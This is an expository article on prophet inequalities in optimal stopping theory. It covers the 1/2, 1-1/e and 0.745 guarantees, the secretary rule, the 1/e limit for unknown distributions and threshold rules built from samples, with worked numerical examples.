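# Prophet inequalities when the reward distributions must be learned from samples

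## What is a prophet inequality, and where does 1-1/e come from?

A prophet inequality is a theorem that compares two players who face the same sequence of random rewards and may each keep one. The gambler sees the rewards one at a time, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can't go back to a rejected one. The prophet knows the whole sequence in advance and takes the largest reward. The theorem guarantees that a gambler who plays well earns, on average, at least a certain fraction of what the prophet earns. That fraction is one half when the rewards come from different distributions. When they all come from the same distribution, a very simple rule already earns 1-1/e of the prophet's average, about 63%.

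Research on prophet inequalities developed in the 1970s within optimal stopping theory, the branch of probability that studies when to act. Computer scientists took it up after Hajiaghayi and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that it also describes a way of selling. A seller with one item meets customers in turn and quotes each a take-it-or-leave-it price. The customers' private valuations correspond to the rewards, and the price corresponds to the lowest reward the seller will accept. In *Prophet Secretary*, Azar, Chiplunkar and Kaplan (2017) give this connection as the main reason for studying the problem. The classical theorems assume that the gambler knows the distributions exactly, but a seller seldom does. She has only a record of past customers, and it is not obvious how much of the guarantee still holds when she must learn the distribution from it. To answer that, we first need to know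 what the guarantee is and which facts about the distribution its proof uses.

### The game with three rewards

Suppose there are three rewards, each independently worth 0, 6 or 12 with equal probability. All three are worth less than 12 with probability (2/3)^3 = 8/27. So the prophet collects 12 with probability 19/27, 6 with probability 7/27 and nothing with probability 1/27, for an average of 10.

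The gambler can find her best play by working backwards. If she reaches the third reward, she should take it, which gives her 6 on average. At the second reward she should therefore take a 12, reject a 0, and be indifferent to a 6, so a game with two rewards left is worth (12 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8. At the first reward she should reject a 6, because continuing is worth 8 on average. The whole game is therefore worth (12 + 8 + 8)/3, or about 9.33. If the draws turn out to be 6, 0, 0, she correctly rejects the 6 and ends with nothing, while the prophet takes the 6. The gap between 9.33 and 10 comes entirely from sequences like this, where her best choice turns out badly.

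This method, backward induction, gives the best possible play whenever the gambler knows the distributions. *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2024) points out that it yields a value for each particular game but reveals little about games in general. Prophet inequalities give general guarantees, usually by way of rules much cruder than the optimal one.

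The n rewards X_1, ..., X_n are never negative, and M is the largest of them. A stopping rule determines, after each reward, whether the gambler accepts it and ends the game. The decision may depend on the rewards so far and a coin flip, but not on the rewards still to come. In the simplest kind of stopping rule, the gambler accepts the first reward above a threshold t, which may stay fixed or change from one reward to the next. The stopping probability is the chance that the gambler accepts one of the rewards. Rewards are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they are independent draws from the same distribution, as in the example.

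The competitive ratio of a stopping rule is the gambler's expected reward divided by the prophet's, E[M], in the worst case. *Lookback Prophet Inequalities* (Benomar, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) writes it as an infimum over all lists of distributions with finite means, of every length n. The 93% in the example is the ratio on one favorable distribution, so it is not a competitive ratio. Because the competitive ratio compares averages, it does not guarantee the gambler's reward in any single play, which may well be zero.

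The shortfall can also be measured by subtraction, but bounding it then requires some limit on the scale of the rewards. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hill and Kertz showed in 1981 that the prophet's lead over the best gambler is at most 1/4. Limiting the spread of the rewards also suffices. Kennedy and Kertz proved in 1997 that if no reward has a standard deviation above σ, the lead is at most σ·√(n-1)/2, however large individual rewards may be. Without any such limit, the lead can be arbitrarily large, since multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies the lead by a thousand. This rescaling does not change the ratio, so the ratio is the natural measure for a gambler who does not know how large the rewards can be.

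Probabilists usually give the gambler the last reward if she has rejected all the others, while computer scientists usually give her nothing if she never stops. *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses the zero convention, which also applies below unless stated otherwise. The choice rarely matters when n is large, but it matters a good deal for one of the examples about ties.

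### Three guarantees for known distributions

The constants 1/2, 1-1/e and about 0.745 appear throughout this literature. They are easy to confuse because all three concern a gambler who knows the distributions.

The constant 1/2 applies when rewards have different distributions and arrive in a fixed order. Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston published this result in 1977 and 1978, and authors often credit the sharp constant to D. J. H. Garling. *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables* (Samuel-Cahn, 1984) then showed that the gambler can guarantee 1/2 with a single fixed threshold, the median of M.

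The proof is short in the form that Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, gives it. Fix a threshold t and let p be the probability that M exceeds it, which is also the stopping probability. Whenever the gambler accepts a reward X_i, split it into t and the surplus X_i - t. The first part contributes p·t to her average. She collects the surplus of reward i only if she gets that far, and the chance of getting that far is at least 1-p, the chance that no reward in the whole sequence passes. Whether she gets there depends only on earlier rewards and so is independent of X_i. The surplus part is therefore at least 1-p times the sum of all the expected surpluses E[(X_i - t)^+], where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. That sum is at least E[M] - t, because the largest reward is one of the terms. Altogether the gambler earns at least

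p·t + (1-p)·(E[M] - t).

If t is the median of M, then p = 1/2 and the expression equals E[M]/2. Setting t = E[M]/2 gives the same value for any p. Zhang notes that every threshold between these two also works, so the gambler has some room for error in choosing t.

No rule can guarantee a ratio better than 1/2, as an example with two rewards shows. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019), in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*, give the standard instance: the first reward is always 1, and the second is 1/ε with a small probability ε and otherwise 0. The gambler earns 1 on average whether she takes the first reward or waits for the second. The prophet takes the second reward only when it is nonzero, and so earns 2 - ε on average. With ε = 0.01, for example, the second reward is 100 with probability 1/100, and the prophet averages 1.99. As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches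 1/2 but never reaches it. No other instance reaches 1/2 either, because Hill and Kertz, in *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations*, proved that the inequality is strict.

The instance depends on the order of the rewards. The safe reward comes first and the risky one comes last, so the gambler must decide whether to take the safe reward before seeing the risky one. I.i.d. rewards can't be arranged this way because they all have the same distribution, so a better guarantee is possible.

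For independent and identically distributed rewards, Hill and Kertz (1982), in *Comparisons of Stop Rule and Supremum Expectations of I.I.D. Random Variables*, studied the smallest number a_n such that the prophet's average is at most a_n times that of the best gambler facing n rewards. They described a_n by a recursion, and researchers generally credit them with the bound a_n ≤ e/(e-1), about 1.582. Taking the reciprocal guarantees the best gambler an average of at least 1-1/e times the prophet's.

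They also conjectured that a_n increases with n and never exceeds 1 + 1/e, about 1.368. Kertz proved in 1986 that a_n converges to about 1.341, which would mean a ratio of about 0.745 for very long sequences. But nobody had proved that the sequence was monotone, so the limit did not guarantee a ratio for any particular n. According to Azar and colleagues, Hill and Kertz could compute the ratio for n up to 10,000, but only 1-1/e was proven for larger n. This remained the case for three decades.

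Two groups moved it in 2017. Abolhassani and colleagues reached 0.738, and the paper *Posted Price Mechanisms for a Random Stream of Customers* reached 0.745. In the journal version of that paper, Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2021), in *Posted Price Mechanisms and Optimal Threshold Strategies for Random Arrivals*, define the constant as 1/β*, where β* is the one solution β of the equation

∫ from 0 to 1 of dy / (y(1 - ln y) + β - 1) = 1.

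This matches the limit found by Kertz, which settles the i.i.d. case. A rule with time-varying thresholds guarantees this much, and no rule guarantees more at every n. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026) gives the reciprocal as 1.3415.

Thus 0.745 is the best ratio that any stopping rule can guarantee in the i.i.d. game. The smaller constant 1-1/e is the best guarantee when the gambler must use the same threshold throughout. This restriction has a large advantage for a gambler who must learn the distribution, because she needs only one threshold instead of n.

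### The proof of 1-1/e

Assume for now that the common distribution is continuous, so that no single value has positive probability. Let X be any one of the rewards. The gambler chooses a threshold t so that P(X > t) = 1/n, and accepts the first reward above t. We call the average number of rewards above the threshold, n · P(X > t), the threshold level q. Here q = 1.

Consider first how often she stops. Each reward fails to pass with probability 1 - 1/n, and the rewards are independent, so all n fail with probability (1 - 1/n)^n. The stopping probability is therefore

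1 - (1 - 1/n)^n.

The probability of stopping is 0.750 for two rewards, 0.704 for three, 0.651 for ten and 0.634 for a hundred. Because 1 - 1/n is less than e^(-1/n), the chance of not stopping, (1 - 1/n)^n, is less than 1/e. The stopping probability therefore stays above 1 - 1/e, or about 0.632, for every n.

Next, how much is the reward worth when she does stop? Suppose she accepts the reward in position i. She got there because the earlier rewards were at most t, and those rewards carry no information about X_i. All she knows about the accepted reward is that it exceeds t. Its mean is t plus the mean surplus given that there is one, and since a surplus occurs with probability 1/n, this equals

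t + n·E[(X - t)^+].

The position i has dropped out: the accepted reward has the same mean wherever the gambler stops.

The last step brings in the prophet. In any play, the largest reward is at most t plus the sum of all the surpluses above t. If no reward exceeds t this is plain. If some do, the largest of them is t plus its own surplus, and adding the other surpluses only makes the total bigger. Taking averages over all plays gives

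E[M] ≤ t + n·E[(X - t)^+],

and the right-hand side is exactly the mean accepted reward. So the gambler, when she stops, does at least as well on average as the prophet does overall. Multiplying by the chance that she stops gives an expected reward of at least (1 - (1 - 1/n)^n)·E[M], which is more than (1 - 1/e)·E[M].

In the three-reward example, t = 6 satisfies the requirement because only a reward of 12 exceeds it, and that reward has probability 1/3. The mean accepted reward is 12, which matches the formula's 6 + 3·2 = 12 and exceeds the prophet's average of 10. The gambler stops with probability 19/27, so she earns about 8.44 on average, more than the theorem's guarantee of 7.04.

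The gambler's expected reward is the probability that she stops times the expected value of the reward she accepts when she does. A higher threshold raises that value but makes her less likely to stop. At level q = 1, the value on stopping already matches the prophet's expected reward, so her guarantee falls short only because in some plays she never stops. For large n, this happens in a share 1/e of plays, about 37%. The average number of rewards above the threshold t is exactly one, but they are spread unevenly across plays. About 37% of plays have none, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more, of which she can use only the first.

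A gambler who keeps the last reward when nothing has passed does slightly better. Goldenshluger and colleagues show that this threshold then guarantees at least

(1 - (1 - 1/n)^(n-1))·E[M] + (1 - 1/n)^(n-1)·E[X],

where the second term is the consolation of the final reward. For distributions with rare large values E[X] is tiny compared with E[M], so in the worst case for large n the improvement vanishes.

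### Why a gambler who never changes her standards cannot do better

The proof wastes something on most distributions, as the gap between 8.44 and 7.04 shows. It wastes nothing if two things hold at once. The prophet should almost always have a reward of about t to fall back on, and surpluses above t should be so rare that two of them almost never occur in the same play. Correa, Dütting and colleagues built an instance with both properties. Each reward takes one of three values:

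- √n/(e-2), a jackpot, with probability 1/n^(3/2);
- 1, with probability 1/√n;
- 0 otherwise.

A sequence of n rewards contains about √n ones on average, so for large n the prophet almost always sees at least one 1. A jackpot appears in only about one sequence in √n, but it adds n · n^(-3/2) · √n/(e-2) = 1/(e-2), or about 1.392, to the prophet's average reward, which comes to about 2.392.

Now consider any gambler who is equally likely to accept at every position she reaches. She should always accept a jackpot and never a 0, so her only choice is how often to accept a 1. Suppose she accepts each 1 with probability α, and let x = α√n be the average number of 1s in the whole sequence that she would accept if she reached them. For large n, the jackpots barely affect how often she stops, and her stopping probability is close to 1 - e^(-x). The mean accepted reward is close to (x + 1.392)/x, because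 the acceptable rewards in the whole sequence have an average total of x from 1s and 1.392 from jackpots. The table shows the product of the stopping probability and the mean accepted reward for several values of x.

| Average number of passing ones, x | Stopping probability | Value on stopping | Expected reward | Share of the prophet's 2.392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 3.784 | 1.489 | 0.622 |
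| 1 | 0.632 | 2.392 | 1.512 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 1.696 | 1.467 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 1.464 | 1.391 | 0.582 |

If she rejects every 1, she earns 1.392 from jackpots alone, a share of 0.582. If she accepts every 1, she takes the first one, almost never reaches a jackpot, and earns about 1, a share of 0.418. The best choice is x = 1, where her share is exactly 1-1/e. The factor e-2 puts the peak at that point. If jackpots contribute c to the average, the gambler earns (1 + c/x)(1 - e^(-x)), and the slope at x = 1 is zero only for c = 1/(e-2).

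The result holds even though the gambler knows the distribution. It applies not only to fixed thresholds but to every rule under which the gambler has the same probability of stopping at each reward she reaches, including rules that draw a fresh random threshold each time. Correa, Foncea and colleagues proved a related limit for a gambler who assigns a threshold to each random variable beforehand and then sees the variables in random order. She also cannot guarantee more than 1-1/e, even if the variables are i.i.d., because the random order prevents her from choosing thresholds based on when each variable appears.

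In each case, the gambler cannot become less demanding as the end approaches. On the three-valued instance, suppose she instead accepts only a jackpot until n^(3/4) rewards remain, and from then on accepts a 1 as well. She misses hardly any jackpots, and the final stretch still contains about n^(1/4) 1s on average, which grows without bound, so her expected reward approaches the prophet's. The instance is therefore hard only for gamblers who keep a constant standard. When all stopping rules are allowed, the worst cases are other distributions, which limit the ratio to 0.745.

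### Ties, and the coin that resolves them

The proof began by choosing t so that a reward exceeds it with probability exactly 1/n. Such a t may not exist if the distribution puts positive probability on single values, and the gambler can then earn much less. Correa, Dütting and colleagues give an example in which each of the n rewards is worth n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. With a fixed threshold, the gambler can sensibly either hold out for the value n or accept everything. No fixed threshold passes one reward on average, because holding out passes 1/n on average and accepting everything passes all n. If she holds out, the value n appears in about one play in n, so she earns about 1 on average. If she accepts everything, she takes the first reward and also earns about 1, while the prophet earns about 2. With n = 100, the averages are 0.995 for holding out, 1.010 for accepting everything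 and 1.985 for the prophet.

The gambler can create the missing option by flipping a coin. She always accepts the value n and accepts a 1 with probability 1/(n+1), flipping afresh each time, so her chance of accepting any given reward is 1/n. An accepted reward is worth 2 - 1/n on average, and she stops with probability 1 - (1 - 1/n)^n. For n = 100, she earns 1.262 on average, which is 64% of the prophet's average. The same method works for every distribution. Goldenshluger and colleagues give the exact bias of the coin that the gambler flips when a reward equals t. With this coin, the proof holds unchanged, because a reward accepted at t contributes t and no surplus.

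The two-valued instance no longer causes a loss in the limit if the gambler may keep the last reward. She can hold out for n and take the 1 at the end if n never comes, so her average tends to 2 and the ratio to 1. Goldenshluger and colleagues make this point about a very similar instance in an earlier paper by Ehsani and colleagues, and add that fixed thresholds achieve a ratio of 1 in the limit on any two-valued distribution. Ties can cause a loss whether or not the gambler may keep the last reward, but showing this when she may requires a third value. Samuel-Cahn gave such an instance in 1984. Rescaled for easier comparison, each reward is n with probability 1/n², 1 with probability 1/√n, and 0 otherwise. The last reward is now worth almost nothing on average, and a fixed threshold without a coin again earns half of the prophet's average in the limit.

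Goldenshluger and colleagues calculate that on this instance the coin with acceptance chance 1/n raises the ratio from 1/2 to 1-1/e, and conclude that 1-1/e is the best that fixed thresholds with coins can guarantee. The conclusion is right, but this instance doesn't prove it, because a coin that accepts more often does better. Jackpots here contribute 1 to the average instead of 1/(e-2), and if about 1.79 ones pass on average, the formula from the previous section gives a ratio of 0.649, which is above 1-1/e. The instance with e-2 does prove the conclusion, under either convention, since its last reward is also worth almost nothing.

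The gambler must know the distribution to choose the right bias for the coin, because the bias depends on the probability that a reward equals t. Rubinstein and colleagues describe a way to break ties without knowing the distribution. The gambler attaches to every reward a second number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compares these numbers whenever two rewards are equal. Ties then have probability zero, and the pairs behave like draws from a continuous distribution. Results proved for continuous distributions therefore carry over to all others.

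### What it means to have samples

A sample is a value drawn from a reward distribution. The gambler sees this value before play but cannot collect it. In the i.i.d. game with sample access, she does not know the common distribution, but she sees k independent samples from it. The n rewards then arrive as before. Correa, Dütting and colleagues write a stopping rule for this game as a list of n functions. The i-th function takes the k samples and the first i rewards as input and returns the probability of accepting reward i. With k = 0, the gambler has only the rewards to learn from. When the rewards have different distributions, she gets samples from each one. Rubinstein and colleagues count samples per distribution in that case and in total in the i.i.d. game.

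The competitive ratio is defined as before, except that the gambler's average is now taken over the samples as well as the rewards. The problem is harder because a gambler who knows the distribution can pick a threshold to suit it, while one who has only samples must fix a single rule first and is then judged on the distribution where that rule does worst. She may be lucky with her samples on one distribution and unlucky on another, and she can't tell which because she doesn't know the scale or shape of the rewards.

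The proof of 1-1/e requires her to know only the value t that a reward exceeds with probability 1/n, not the whole distribution. The useful measure of her data is therefore the sample ratio β = k/n, the number of samples divided by the number of rewards, because β is also the average number of samples above t. If k is much smaller than n, she will most likely see no samples above t, where she should accept rewards. With k = n, she sees one on average, but still sees none with probability about 1/e.

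## What can the gambler guarantee with no samples at all?

Suppose the gambler knows only that the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, and has no samples of it. Before play, she cannot find the threshold that a reward exceeds with probability 1/n. She can still compare the rewards as they arrive, and a rule that uses only these comparisons guarantees her 1/e of the prophet's average, about 37%.

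### The secretary rule

The rule comes from the older secretary problem. An employer interviews n candidates in random order, must hire or reject each on the spot, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. For large n, she should reject the first n/e candidates, about 37% of them, and then hire the first who is better than everyone before. The gambler can treat rewards the same way. The rewards she skips form an exploration phase, which she uses only to learn.

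Let m be the length of the exploration phase. The largest reward of the whole sequence is equally likely to sit at any position i, so each position has chance 1/n. If i is greater than m, she is still playing at position i exactly when the best of the first i-1 rewards fell in the exploration phase, which has chance m/(i-1). Adding over all positions after m, she takes the largest reward with probability

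(m/n) · (1/m + 1/(m+1) + ... + 1/(n-1)).

If m = xn and n is large, this probability is close to x·ln(1/x), which reaches its maximum of 1/e at x = 1/e. The maximum is slightly higher for shorter sequences. It is 0.399 with ten rewards and three skipped, and 0.371 with a hundred rewards and 37 skipped.

Correa and colleagues turn this into a prophet inequality by observing that drawing n i.i.d. rewards amounts to drawing n values and then shuffling them. For any fixed set of n values, the gambler takes the largest with probability at least 1/e over the random order, so on average she earns at least 1/e times that value. Averaging over the values then guarantees her at least E[M]/e, whatever the distribution.

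In the game with three rewards worth 0, 6 or 12, she skips one reward and breaks ties at random. Three of the six possible orders give her the largest reward, one gives her the second largest, and two give her nothing. The largest averages 10 and the second largest 6, so she earns 10/2 + 6/6 = 6 on average. A gambler who knew the distribution and used the fixed threshold would earn 8.44.

The proof gives her no credit for rewards other than the largest. In a long sequence she takes the largest in about 37% of plays, never stops in another 37%, because the largest was in the exploration phase, and takes some other reward in the remaining 26%. What those other rewards are worth depends on the distribution. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2020), in *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets*, derive an exact formula. Pick any amount x, and let a be the probability that the prophet gets less than x. For long sequences,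 the gambler's chance of getting at least x, divided by the prophet's chance, is

(1/e) · ∫ from 1/e to 1 of (1 - a^t) / ((1 - a)·t²) dt.

Here t is the position as a fraction of n. The gambler reaches position tn with probability 1/(et), and the reward there is the best so far with probability 1/(tn). A best-so-far reward at that position has the same distribution as the maximum of tn draws, so it is at least x with probability 1 - a^t. The formula gives 0.632 for amounts the prophet almost always gets, 0.414 for an amount the prophet gets half the time, and 1/e for amounts the prophet hardly ever gets. The secretary rule therefore earns as little as 1/e of the prophet's average only when nearly all of that average comes from rare, huge rewards.

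### Do the values themselves help?

The secretary rule ignores how large the rewards are, which looks wasteful. For instance, if the rewards are uniform between 0 and some unknown limit, a few dozen of them are enough to estimate the limit quite accurately. One would expect a gambler who uses the values to beat 1/e.

Without samples, the gambler cannot guarantee much more than 1/e of the prophet's average when there are many rewards. Correa, Dütting and colleagues, in *Prophet Inequalities for I.I.D. Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, proved that for every δ > 0 and every sufficiently large n, each stopping rule has some distribution on which it earns at most 1/e + δ of that average. This is hard to prove because a rule can be any list of n functions of the rewards seen so far, and there is no obvious best rule to analyze. Their proof shows that every rule has a set of values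 on which it effectively only compares rewards with one another.

With n = 2 the argument is short. If the gambler rejects the first reward, she should take the second, so her whole rule is a function p(x), the probability that she accepts a first reward worth x. Suppose the two rewards are a small value v and a large value u in random order. She ends up with u if she accepts it when it comes first, or if she rejects v when v comes first. Her chance is

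1/2 + (p(u) - p(v))/2.

So if p rises with x, she does better than even on every pair, and the values carry some information. But p can't exceed 1, so it must eventually flatten out. With p(x) = x/(x+1), v = 1,000 and u = 1,000,000, her chance of getting u is only 0.5005.

The same thing happens when p is not increasing. The sequence p(1), p(2), p(3), ... stays between 0 and 1, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem it has a subsequence that converges to some number q. For any ε > 0, p is therefore within ε of q on an infinite set of whole numbers. If the gambler accepts only even numbers, for example, the even numbers are such a set, with q = 1. Choose v and a far larger u from this set, and let each reward be u with a tiny probability and v otherwise. Almost all of the prophet's average comes from plays in which exactly one reward is u, and the gambler gets u in barely more than half of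 them. With two rewards and an unknown distribution, no rule guarantees more than 1/2.

### What Ramsey's theorem contributes

In a longer game, the gambler's decision at position i may depend on all i rewards seen so far. Correa and colleagues call a rule ε-value-oblivious on a set V of whole numbers if each position i has a single probability q_i such that, whenever the first i rewards are distinct members of V and the latest is the largest, the gambler accepts the latest with probability within ε of q_i. On V, her response to a new best reward therefore depends on its position and hardly at all on its size. Their central lemma is that for any rule with guarantee α and any ε > 0, there is a rule with the same guarantee that is ε-value-oblivious on some infinite set.

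The proof begins by replacing the gambler's rule with one that ignores the order of the earlier rewards. At position i, the new rule accepts with the probability that the original rule stops there, given that it got there with these earlier values in some order. The new rule then reaches each position with each collection of earlier values exactly as often as the original, and it earns the same average. Shuffling the earlier rewards at each step and applying the original rule to the shuffled list can change the average, because the original rule may be more likely to reach position i under some orders than under others.

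After this step, the chance of accepting a new best reward at position i depends only on the set of i values seen, since the current reward must be the largest of them. We divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals of width 2ε, give each interval a color, and color every set of i whole numbers by the interval that contains its acceptance probability. Ramsey's theorem (1930) guarantees that for any such coloring with finitely many colors, there is an infinite set of numbers whose i-element subsets all share one color. Within that set, the acceptance probability at position i is constant up to ε. Applying the theorem for position 1, then inside the resulting set for position 2, and so on through position n, leaves an infinite set that serves as V.

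If a gambler accepts a new best at position 2 only when it is more than twice the first reward, her decision depends on the rewards' values as well as their order. But if all rewards are powers of three, a new best at position 2 is always at least three times the first reward, so she always accepts it and her test has no effect.

### One rare jackpot

The set V is the raw material for the hard distribution. From it, Correa and colleagues choose n³ ordinary values and a jackpot u that is at least n³ times the largest ordinary value. Each reward is

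- u, with probability 1/n²;
- otherwise one of the n³ ordinary values, all equally likely.

When n = 100, the jackpot appears in about 1% of plays and adds about u/100 to the prophet's average, while the ordinary values together add at most a millionth of u. Two jackpots appear in about one play in 20,000, and two rewards coincide in about 0.5% of plays. So the ratio is almost exactly the probability that the gambler takes the jackpot in a play with one jackpot and no ties.

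In such a play, all orders of the rewards are equally likely. Since her rule is ε-value-oblivious on V, she accepts a new best at position i with probability close to q_i. A second rule that accepts a new best with probability exactly q_i disagrees with hers with probability at most ε at each position. Over the whole sequence, the two rules' chances of taking the jackpot therefore differ by at most nε, which is 1/n if ε = 1/n². The second rule uses only comparisons, so it is a rule for the secretary problem, where no rule wins with probability above 1/e in the limit.

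The many ordinary values are essential, because if they were all equal, the gambler could wait for the first reward larger than the rest. With a hundred distinct rewards in random order, a new best appears about five times per play, and each time it might be the jackpot. She might try to use the jackpot's size by rejecting any new best that is less than a million times the previous one. But any infinite set on which this rule is value-oblivious must have members that all lie more than a factor of a million apart, so the ordinary values then pass her test as easily as the jackpot does.

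### A small number of samples changes nothing

If the gambler has k samples and k/n tends to zero, the limit is still 1/e. Correa and colleagues explain this by noting that a gambler without samples can imitate one who has them by skipping the first k rewards, using them as samples, and playing on the rest.

If the gambler skips k of n rewards, the best of the remaining n-k averages at least (n-k)/n times the best of all n, because the largest reward is equally likely to be in any position. Suppose some rule guaranteed 40% with 100 samples and 9,900 rewards. A gambler with no samples and 10,000 rewards could then skip the first 100, use them as samples, and guarantee at least 39.6%, which the impossibility result rules out for long sequences. The same reasoning rules out any improvement from √n or n/ln n samples.

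This argument gives a weaker bound once the number of samples is a fixed fraction of n, because skipping that many rewards significantly lowers the gambler's expected reward. With βn samples, it shows only that the guarantee is at most (1+β)/e.

### Knowing the candidates in advance

In the impossibility result, an adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the gambler's rule. This seems unfair to the gambler, who may know something about the distribution in advance. For example, a merchant may know how customers value an item on good and bad days, and how common good days are, without knowing which kind of day it is. She can choose her rule to suit this information.

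The 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues models this with a finite list of distributions and a probability for each. All n rewards are independent draws from one distribution, picked from the list according to these probabilities. The gambler knows the list and the probabilities but not which distribution was picked. She therefore knows the joint distribution of the rewards and can find her best strategy by backward induction. Even so, for every δ > 0 and every sufficiently large n, there is a list on which no rule earns more than a fraction 1/e + δ of the prophet's average.

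Their proof treats the problem as a zero-sum game. An adversary chooses the list and its probabilities, the gambler chooses a rule, and the gambler's payoff is her average reward minus (1/e + δ) times the prophet's. If the gambler must commit first, the earlier impossibility result makes her payoff negative. A minimax theorem would show that moving second doesn't help her, but such theorems require limits on the players' options. The original construction has no such limits, because the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem doesn't bound the values in V. Correa and colleagues therefore use a finite version, which gives a number p, depending on n but not on the rule, such that every rule has a hard distribution on the whole numbers from 1 to p. There are then only finitely many deterministic rules, so the minimax theorem applies. It allows the gambler to pick a deterministic rule at random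 before play, whereas the stopping rules in this problem randomize during play. A 1953 theorem of Kuhn shows that the two kinds of randomness achieve the same results.

This also settled a question about exchangeable rewards, whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. If a distribution is chosen at random and rewards are then drawn independently from it, the rewards are exchangeable but generally not independent, because an early high reward makes later high rewards more likely. Elton and Kertz had shown in 1991 that a gambler who knows the joint distribution can guarantee at least 1/e, and that the best ratio is 1/2 for two rewards and never increases with n. Hill and Kertz asked in their 1992 survey for the largest constant that holds for every n, and the new result shows that it is 1/e.

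In the finite construction, all values are powers of n³, and the hard distribution uses n³ + 1 of them, so with n = 100 its largest value is at least 10^6,000,000 times its smallest. No market has prices like that, so the theorem limits what anyone can prove for all distributions, but a particular seller can learn little from it. Correa and colleagues leave open whether better ratios are possible when n is small or the list of possible values is short, as it is for the merchant with two kinds of day. The theorem also doesn't cover a gambler who has side information about each reward as well as its value.

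### A fixed distribution and a growing number of rewards

Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, reach a much more favorable conclusion by fixing the distribution and asking whether the gambler's share of the prophet's average tends to 1 as n grows. Petruccelli (1985), in *Maximin Optimal Stopping for Normally Distributed Random Variables*, had already found a rule with this property for normal rewards of unknown mean and variance. Goldenshluger and Zeevi's result does not require knowing the family of the distribution, but it does depend on how the distribution's largest values behave.

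For most familiar distributions, if we shift the maximum M of n draws by some b_n and divide by some a_n > 0, its distribution approaches a fixed limit as n grows. That is, P(M ≤ a_n·x + b_n) tends to exp(-(1 + γx)^(-1/γ)) for some γ, or to exp(-e^(-x)) when γ = 0. The sign of γ determines the extreme-value class.

| Extreme-value class | Upper tail | Examples | Best share of the prophet's average as n grows |
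|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull (γ < 0) | Ends at a finite maximum | Uniform | Tends to 1 |
| Gumbel (γ = 0) | Thinner than any power law | Exponential, normal | Tends to 1 |
| Fréchet (γ > 0) | Power law | Pareto | Stays below 1 |

The gambler achieves this with a rule that uses only comparisons, like the secretary rule, but she aims for any of the k largest rewards. After an exploration phase, she at first accepts only a reward that is the best so far, later one that is among the two best so far, then among the three best, and so on up to k. The times at which she relaxes this standard depend only on n and k. For k = 2, her chance of success in a long sequence is 0.574, compared with 0.368 for the secretary rule. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that her chance of failure is at most 11e^(-k/24) whenever n > 7. For large n and k, her chance of failure is close to 0.717^k, which is about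 0.1% for k = 20.

When she succeeds, she loses at most the gap between the largest reward and the k-th largest. With 1,000 uniform rewards and k = 20, that gap averages about 2% of the prophet's reward. With exponential rewards and the same k, it averages almost half of the prophet's reward when n = 1,000, and still about a quarter when n is a million. By choosing k to suit the class, she can reduce her proportional shortfall to the order of (ln n)/n for uniform rewards, but only to (ln ln ln n)/(ln n) for exponential or normal ones. Her ignorance of the distribution explains little of this slow rate, because even a gambler who knew the exponential distribution could not get below the order of 1/ln n.

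With Fréchet tails, the largest reward often exceeds the second largest by a substantial fraction, so a gambler who misses the largest often loses a substantial part of it. In long sequences, no rule takes the largest reward with probability above 3/5, even if the gambler knows the distribution. Her share of the expected maximum therefore cannot tend to 1.

These results are consistent with the limit of 1/e because the hard distribution depends on the number of rewards. For n = 100, each reward is the jackpot with probability 1/10,000. If that distribution stays fixed and the sequence grows to a million rewards, about a hundred of them are jackpots, and a gambler who aims for the 20 largest rewards almost always gets a jackpot. For a million rewards, however, the hard distribution has a jackpot probability of one in a trillion. Goldenshluger and Zeevi show that the gambler does well on each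 distribution in the two favorable classes once the sequence is long enough, but Correa and colleagues show that no single length is enough for every distribution.

The favorable result does not require learning the distribution either, since the rule doesn't use the size of a reward. The rule works because the top few rewards in these two classes are nearly equal when n is large enough, so the gambler loses little by missing the largest. If she knows that her rewards have such a distribution and that the sequence is long, she should aim for the top k. Without that knowledge, she can guarantee at most 1/e until she has a number of samples proportional to n.

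## How do n-1 samples bring back 1-1/e?

With far fewer than n samples, the gambler can guarantee only about 1/e of the prophet's average. With n-1 samples she can guarantee at least 1-1/e, as much as a single threshold would guarantee her if she knew the distribution. This is very little data, since watching one earlier play of the same game to the end would give her n samples. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025), in *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping*, use sample-based rules this way, as a minimum standard for a gambler who plays the same game many times.

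The proof of 1-1/e uses a threshold t that a reward exceeds with probability 1/n. The gambler can't estimate t accurately from n-1 samples, because on average fewer than one of them lies above it. She can still reach 1-1/e without an accurate estimate, but the most obvious way of using the samples gives her only 1/2.

### The largest sample as a fixed threshold

The obvious rule is to take the largest sample as a fixed threshold T and accept the first reward above it. Assume again that the distribution is continuous, so ties don't occur. The n-1 samples and any one reward are n independent draws, each equally likely to be the largest, so that reward exceeds T with probability 1/n, which is the acceptance chance the gambler wants.

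She nevertheless stops too rarely. The samples and rewards together are 2n-1 independent draws. If the largest of them all is a reward, that reward exceeds T, so she accepts it or an earlier one. If the largest is a sample, no reward exceeds T and she ends with nothing. Since n of the 2n-1 draws are rewards, her stopping probability is

n/(2n-1) = 1/2 + 1/(4n-2).

If she accepts a reward at position i, it exceeds all n-1 samples and the i-1 rewards she rejected. It is the largest of n-1+i draws, so its average value is at least E[M], the average of the largest of n draws. The rule therefore guarantees slightly more than 1/2.

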